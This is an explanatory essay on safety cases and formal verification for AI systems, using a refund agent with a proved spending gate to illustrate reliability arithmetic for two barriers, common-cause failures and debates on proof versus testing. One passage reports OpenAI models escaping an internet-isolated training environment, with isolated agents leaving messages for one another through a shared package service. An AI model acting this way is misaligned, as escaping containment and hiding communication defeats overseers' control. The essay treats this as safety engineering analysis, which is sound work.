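Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, as a test result or a proof does, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. A useful case also lists its assumptions and any doubts that could defeat it. For the gate, it might look like this:

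| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The running gate never approves more than 100 in a day |
| Argument | The Lean definition keeps the limit, and the running code behaves like the definition |
| Evidence | The proof, and tests that compare the code with the definition |
| Assumptions | The ledger returns the true total, and the gate handles one request at a time |
| Doubt | After a crash, a second copy of the gate might start before the first has stopped |

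The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to leave out. The theorem is about a few lines of Lean, so without the comparison tests it would be no evidence about the program that the shop runs. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case for an AI system that gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. A reader can't tell why the evidence should be enough.

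The shop has three options for the doubt in the last row. It can change the design so that two copies can't both update the total. It can look for evidence, for example by crashing the gate repeatedly in a test system. Or it can leave the doubt in the case and let the owner decide whether to accept it.

Safety cases are harder to keep up to date for AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice. A good safety case records in advance which evidence such a change would invalidate, so staff know what to measure again.

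### Safety cases at AI companies

In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggested that developers could start by arguing that their models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, they would have to argue that safeguards work or that the models won't use their capabilities to cause one.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards for each stage from training to public release. A model must pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release. The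 reviews evaluate both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. They mainly object that developers tend to wait until a model is finished, then argue that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds at it is only one step in the argument. A case written at the end can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

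OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this complaint, because they apply while a model is still in training. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the documents influence decisions. One sign would be a case that led a company to change a design or cancel a run.

### Two barriers, one of them possibly perfect

An assurance case can describe two barriers against the same harm without showing how much protection they give together. Bev Littlewood faced this problem in the early 1990s while helping to assess the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. The station has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim the code is fault-free, so the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software, so it might have no design faults.

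Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how to combine a failure rate with a chance of perfection. To apply their result, suppose that the shop tells its language model how much of the day's limit is left and instructs it never to propose more. The model fails if it does so anyway, and the shop finds that this happens on 1 request in 1,000. (This is a different failure from proposing an unjustified refund.)

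The second barrier is the gate. Littlewood and Rushby call a barrier perfect if it will never fail, however long it is used. The gate is imperfect if there is even one situation in which it would approve a refund that breaks the limit. The shop estimates a 1% chance that the gate is imperfect.

If *p*ₘ is the model's failure rate and *q* is the chance that the gate is imperfect, then

P(limit broken) ≤ P(model fails and gate is imperfect) = *p*ₘ × *q* = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

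So the gated routes fail at most once in 100,000 requests, leaving aside mistakes by the payment client. The inequality is conservative because it counts an imperfect gate as failing every time the model does. In practice, a gate with one rare flaw would still stop most excessive proposals.

The multiplication requires the two events to be independent once *p*ₘ and *q* are known. Littlewood and Rushby argue that they are, because a flaw is a lasting property of the gate and doesn't vary between requests. Knowing that the gate has a flaw therefore doesn't help predict whether the model will fail on the next request.

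This reasoning doesn't work for two barriers that both fail now and then. Suppose the shop replaced the gate with a second language model that also fails on 1 request in 1,000. Multiplying the rates would give one joint failure in a million. But suppose that 1% of requests are confusing, that each model fails on a tenth of those, and that neither fails on any others. Each model still fails on 1 request in 1,000, yet both fail on

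0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of requests, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the product. Real language models do tend to fail together. Tan cites Kim et al. (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 models, with high correlations among the larger and more accurate ones even when they came from different companies.

### How to read one in 100,000

The figure is an average that accounts for the shop not knowing whether its gate is perfect. Imagine 100 shops whose gates are equally likely to be perfect, and suppose one gate has a flaw. The flawed gate lets an excessive refund through on at most 1 request in 1,000, and the other 99 gates never do. The average rate across all 100 shops is therefore at most 1 in 100,000, but no individual shop needs to have that rate.

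This matters over a long period. If every request had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, a shop that handled a million requests would almost certainly have at least one failure. With a gate that is 99% likely to be perfect, the chance of any failure in those million requests is at most 1%. But if the gate is imperfect, about a thousand requests could fail.

The same reasoning applies when an attacker can make the model fail every time. The model's failure rate is then 1 instead of 0.001, and the bound rises to 1%. There is still a 99% chance that the gate has no flaw for the attacker to find.

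All of this depends on the 1%, which nobody can measure by running the gate. It is a judgement based on how simple the gate is and how thoroughly people have checked it. A valid proof supports that judgement but doesn't guarantee perfection, because the specification might be wrong. The 1% therefore has to cover a misstated limit, a compiler bug and a second copy of the gate, as well as any mistake in the proof. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for a carefully verified barrier, but acknowledge that assessors have no experience of estimating them. If testing or proof reveals a fault during the final assessment, they say, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers must replace the whole barrier.

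A second barrier can also cause failures. A faulty gate might refuse a refund of 20 when the total is only 60, and the shop would lose a customer's goodwill without gaining any protection. Littlewood and Rushby count such failures separately, multiply the rate of each kind of failure by its cost, and add the results. A wrongly refused refund probably costs the shop little, but an unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive.

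### What the assessor's own uncertainty adds

The independence argument assumes both probabilities are known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and one discovery can change both estimates. If the model keeps exceeding the limit in tests, the assessor may suspect that the shop never defined the limit properly, and therefore trust the gate less too.

Suppose the assessor thinks two situations equally likely. If the shop understood the limit, the model fails on 2 requests in 10,000 and the gate has a 0.2% chance of being imperfect. If it didn't, the figures are 18 in 10,000 and 1.8%. On average, the model still fails on 1 request in 1,000 and the gate still has a 1% chance of being imperfect. But the bound is now

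½ × (0.0002 × 0.002) + ½ × (0.0018 × 0.018) ≈ 0.000016,

or 1.6 in 100,000 instead of 1. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, later treated this dependence between an assessor's beliefs as the normal case.

Littlewood and Rushby handle it by setting aside a probability *C* for causes that would defeat both barriers at once. They assume that if such a cause exists, both barriers are certain to fail. The bound becomes

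*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*ₘ × *q*,

where the model's rate and the gate's chance of imperfection are now the assessor's average estimates. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for *C*. With the shop's figures, the total is then about 2 in 100,000.

For the refund agent, the ledger is an obvious common cause of failure, because the model reads the remaining limit from it and the gate reads the day's total. If a restored backup reset the ledger's total to 0 after the gate had approved 90, the model could follow its instructions and still propose another 50, and the gate would approve it. If the same person wrote the model's instructions and the gate's specification, a wrong definition of the limit would also affect both barriers.

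Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flight over Europe in February 2005 in which two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge. It gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The flawed method of judging the computers' health had disabled both the pumping and the warning.

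OpenAI had a similar experience in July 2026, when its models escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models used an internal service for distributing software packages. Agents that should have been isolated from one another left messages there, and the service also gave them a route to the internet, so one shared service undermined both kinds of isolation. After a smaller escape in September, OpenAI added blocks to two independent layers.

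Common causes also limit the benefit of better barriers. If the model failed on 1 request in 10,000 and the gate had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, their product would be 1 in 100 million. But with *C* at 1 in 100,000, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. For this kind of reason, British assessors often reject any claimed failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

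Littlewood and Rushby also mention a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't require independent beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the model fails on fewer than 1 request in 1,000, and 90% sure that the chance of an imperfect gate is below 1%. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the joint rate is below 1 in 100,000. The assessor's 95% is a degree of belief, so the shop can't simply replace it with the 95% limit from a test of 3,000 conversations with no failures, which is 95% in a different sense.

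### When some requests avoid the gate

The bound applies only to requests that go through both barriers. Suppose a quarter of requests take the bulk-refund route, where the model's own restraint is the only barrier. The overall rate is at most

0.75 × 0.00001 + 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.0002575,

or about 2.6 in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the ungated quarter. The shop can use the same formula to compare possible improvements:

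| Change | Upper limit on failures per million requests |
|---|---|
| None | 258 |
| Make the gate certain to be perfect | 250 |
| Halve the model's failure rate | 129 |
| Send every request through the gate | 10 |

A perfect gate would lower the rate only to 2.5 in 10,000. Closing the ungated route would cut the rate by a factor of about 26, even if the gate had a 1% chance of being imperfect. Common causes could add at most about 10 failures to each row, which would double the last figure but hardly change the others.

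The 25% figure is an assumption about customers. Neither it nor the 1 in 1,000 figure applies to someone who sets out to cheat the shop, and for that person the first row of the table is far too optimistic.

### How much testing can proof replace in software?

People who agree on this arithmetic may still disagree about how much can be proved. For ordinary software, much of the dispute is about what proofs cost and what people still have to review.

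Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. For most systems, proofs had cost more than the bugs they would prevent, and developers had little reason to pay for proofs because users bear much of the cost of bugs. AI lowers the cost by writing the proofs. At seL4's rate of half a person-day per line, proving the shop's 100-line gate would take 50 person-days, which would be hard to justify for a limit of 100 a day. At the few dollars per line that Ho and colleagues estimated for their cryptographic code, the proof would cost a few hundred dollars, and someone would still need time to review the specification.

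Kleppmann adds that AI also increases the need for proofs, because people can't carefully review all the code it writes. He hopes that programmers will eventually have as little reason to read AI-written code as they now have to read a compiler's machine code. They would still have to get the specification right, but he expects that to be much easier than writing proofs by hand.

Alperen Keles, a software researcher, argued for testing in the same month. Most programs have no formal specification, so a language model would have to write one from a person's description, and no machine can confirm that the specification matches what the person meant. Tests can also measure things that are hard to model, such as how fast a program runs on a particular processor. They also help when an agent fails to prove a theorem, since it may not know whether the theorem is false or the proof is just difficult.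 For the gate that compares before it adds, a single test with a total of 80 and a request for 30 shows that the theorem is false.

By November 2026, Keles agreed in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formal verification had gone mainstream, but still trusted a bug report more than a statement that a system is "formally verified". Anyone can run the input in a bug report and see the failure. A proof's claim covers every input, and a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover can undermine it.

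Keles also thinks that AI has weakened an informal safeguard. When verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and others reviewed and built on the result. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than anyone can examine in that way. Keles therefore wants people to stop saying "formally verified" and to state which properties of which program they have proved, and what they are taking on trust.

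Kleppmann and Keles both accept that nobody needs to read a proof that a sound checker has accepted, and both expect the specification to become the difficult part. They disagree about how much people will still have to read. In the SymCrypt work, the core specification was about a sixth as long as the Rust code, which supports Kleppmann's hope, but the Signal proof required trust in 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which supports Keles's caution. For our gate, three short theorems are easier to review than 100 lines of code, so Kleppmann's approach fits well, provided that someone also tests how the shop runs the gate.

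Making proofs easier to produce helps less with software whose correctness has no agreed definition. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine must do, but whether a seat is comfortable depends on who sits in it. Similarly, the shop can prove that its refund page displays the correct amount, but only customers can tell it whether the page is confusing.

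### Can proof extend to the world outside the software?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal to use proofs to limit what an AI system does in the world. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on probability, such as at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unacceptable effect.

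The refund gate is a small example of this pattern. Its world model is a running total, its specification is the limit of 100, and Lean is the verifier. Extending the guarantee to fair treatment would require a world model that predicts how customers respond to what the agent writes.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several lines of research towards this goal. One would turn part of a learned model's knowledge into formally verified code. The report gives the example of a physicist who can write down a method for steering a rocket, but not the method by which they recognise their own mother. Similarly, the shop could move its rules about return periods into verified code, but would have difficulty moving the judgement of whether a vase looks broken. Another line would build large systems from small verified components, starting with the hardware.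 The report calls world models with formal guarantees "challenging to construct".

World models that a verifier can reason about are still a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes agents that would learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version of it, so that a verifier could reason about the symbolic one. The paper presents this as a vision, supported by early results such as world models for which researchers can measure the error introduced by simplification. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and warns that accurate prediction alone doesn't make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the execution of an action, and later updates can preserve them.

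Even a small error in a world model can matter more than the proof. If the model gives a probability δ of an unacceptable outcome over *n* steps, and its probabilities at each step are off by at most ε, the real probability can be as high as

δ + *n*ε.

Suppose a model of the shop's customers predicts that at most 1 in 1,000 conversations ends with the agent misleading an honest customer. If a conversation has 10 steps and the model is off by up to 1 percentage point at each, the real rate could be as high as 0.001 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.101, or about 1 in 10. To guarantee even that rate, the shop has to know that the error is at most 1 point in every situation the agent might create. Past conversations can provide evidence of this only for situations similar to those they cover.

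Andrew Dickson raised the general objection in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, so its conclusion applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. Dickson doubts that anyone can model the systems involved in the most serious AI threats in enough detail, or measure their starting conditions precisely enough. These systems include people and living cells, which are far harder to describe than a ledger.

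Others in the debate pointed to computer chips, whose designers prove small circuits correct but still rely on random tests for the whole chip. In one project, proving a single division circuit correct took seven and a half hours of computing. If engineers can't prove everything about a chip they designed themselves, the argument goes, they have little hope of doing so for an advanced AI system and its surroundings.

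Supporters of the proposal reply that chip designers mostly use automatic search, which becomes less effective as circuits grow. Designers already have informal reasons to believe the whole chip works, and AI could turn those reasons into a proof. Engineers need to do the computation only once, and they can reuse the result when they prove larger systems correct. A formal proof also lets a buyer check a design without trusting the company that made it.

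Later developments support this reply for software. The xv6 proof, for example, covered a complete operating-system kernel. But the reply doesn't address Dickson's point about the physical world, because people design a chip's logic to follow exact rules. Even the xv6 proof relied on assumptions about how memory and disks behave.

A partial answer is to base the world model on cautious assumptions instead of accurate predictions. The proof about the gate already does this, since it holds for anything the language model might propose. A robot's world model could likewise assume that a person may move in any direction at up to a certain speed. The guarantee then holds as long as no one exceeds that speed, which engineers can test. But if the model allows for everything people might do, the robot may have no safe action except to stop.

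More proofs will help settle the dispute about software, since researchers can compare how much time and money the proofs take and which bugs remain. But proofs won't show how well a world model describes people or cells, so researchers have to compare its predictions with what happens, including in situations that the AI system brings about.
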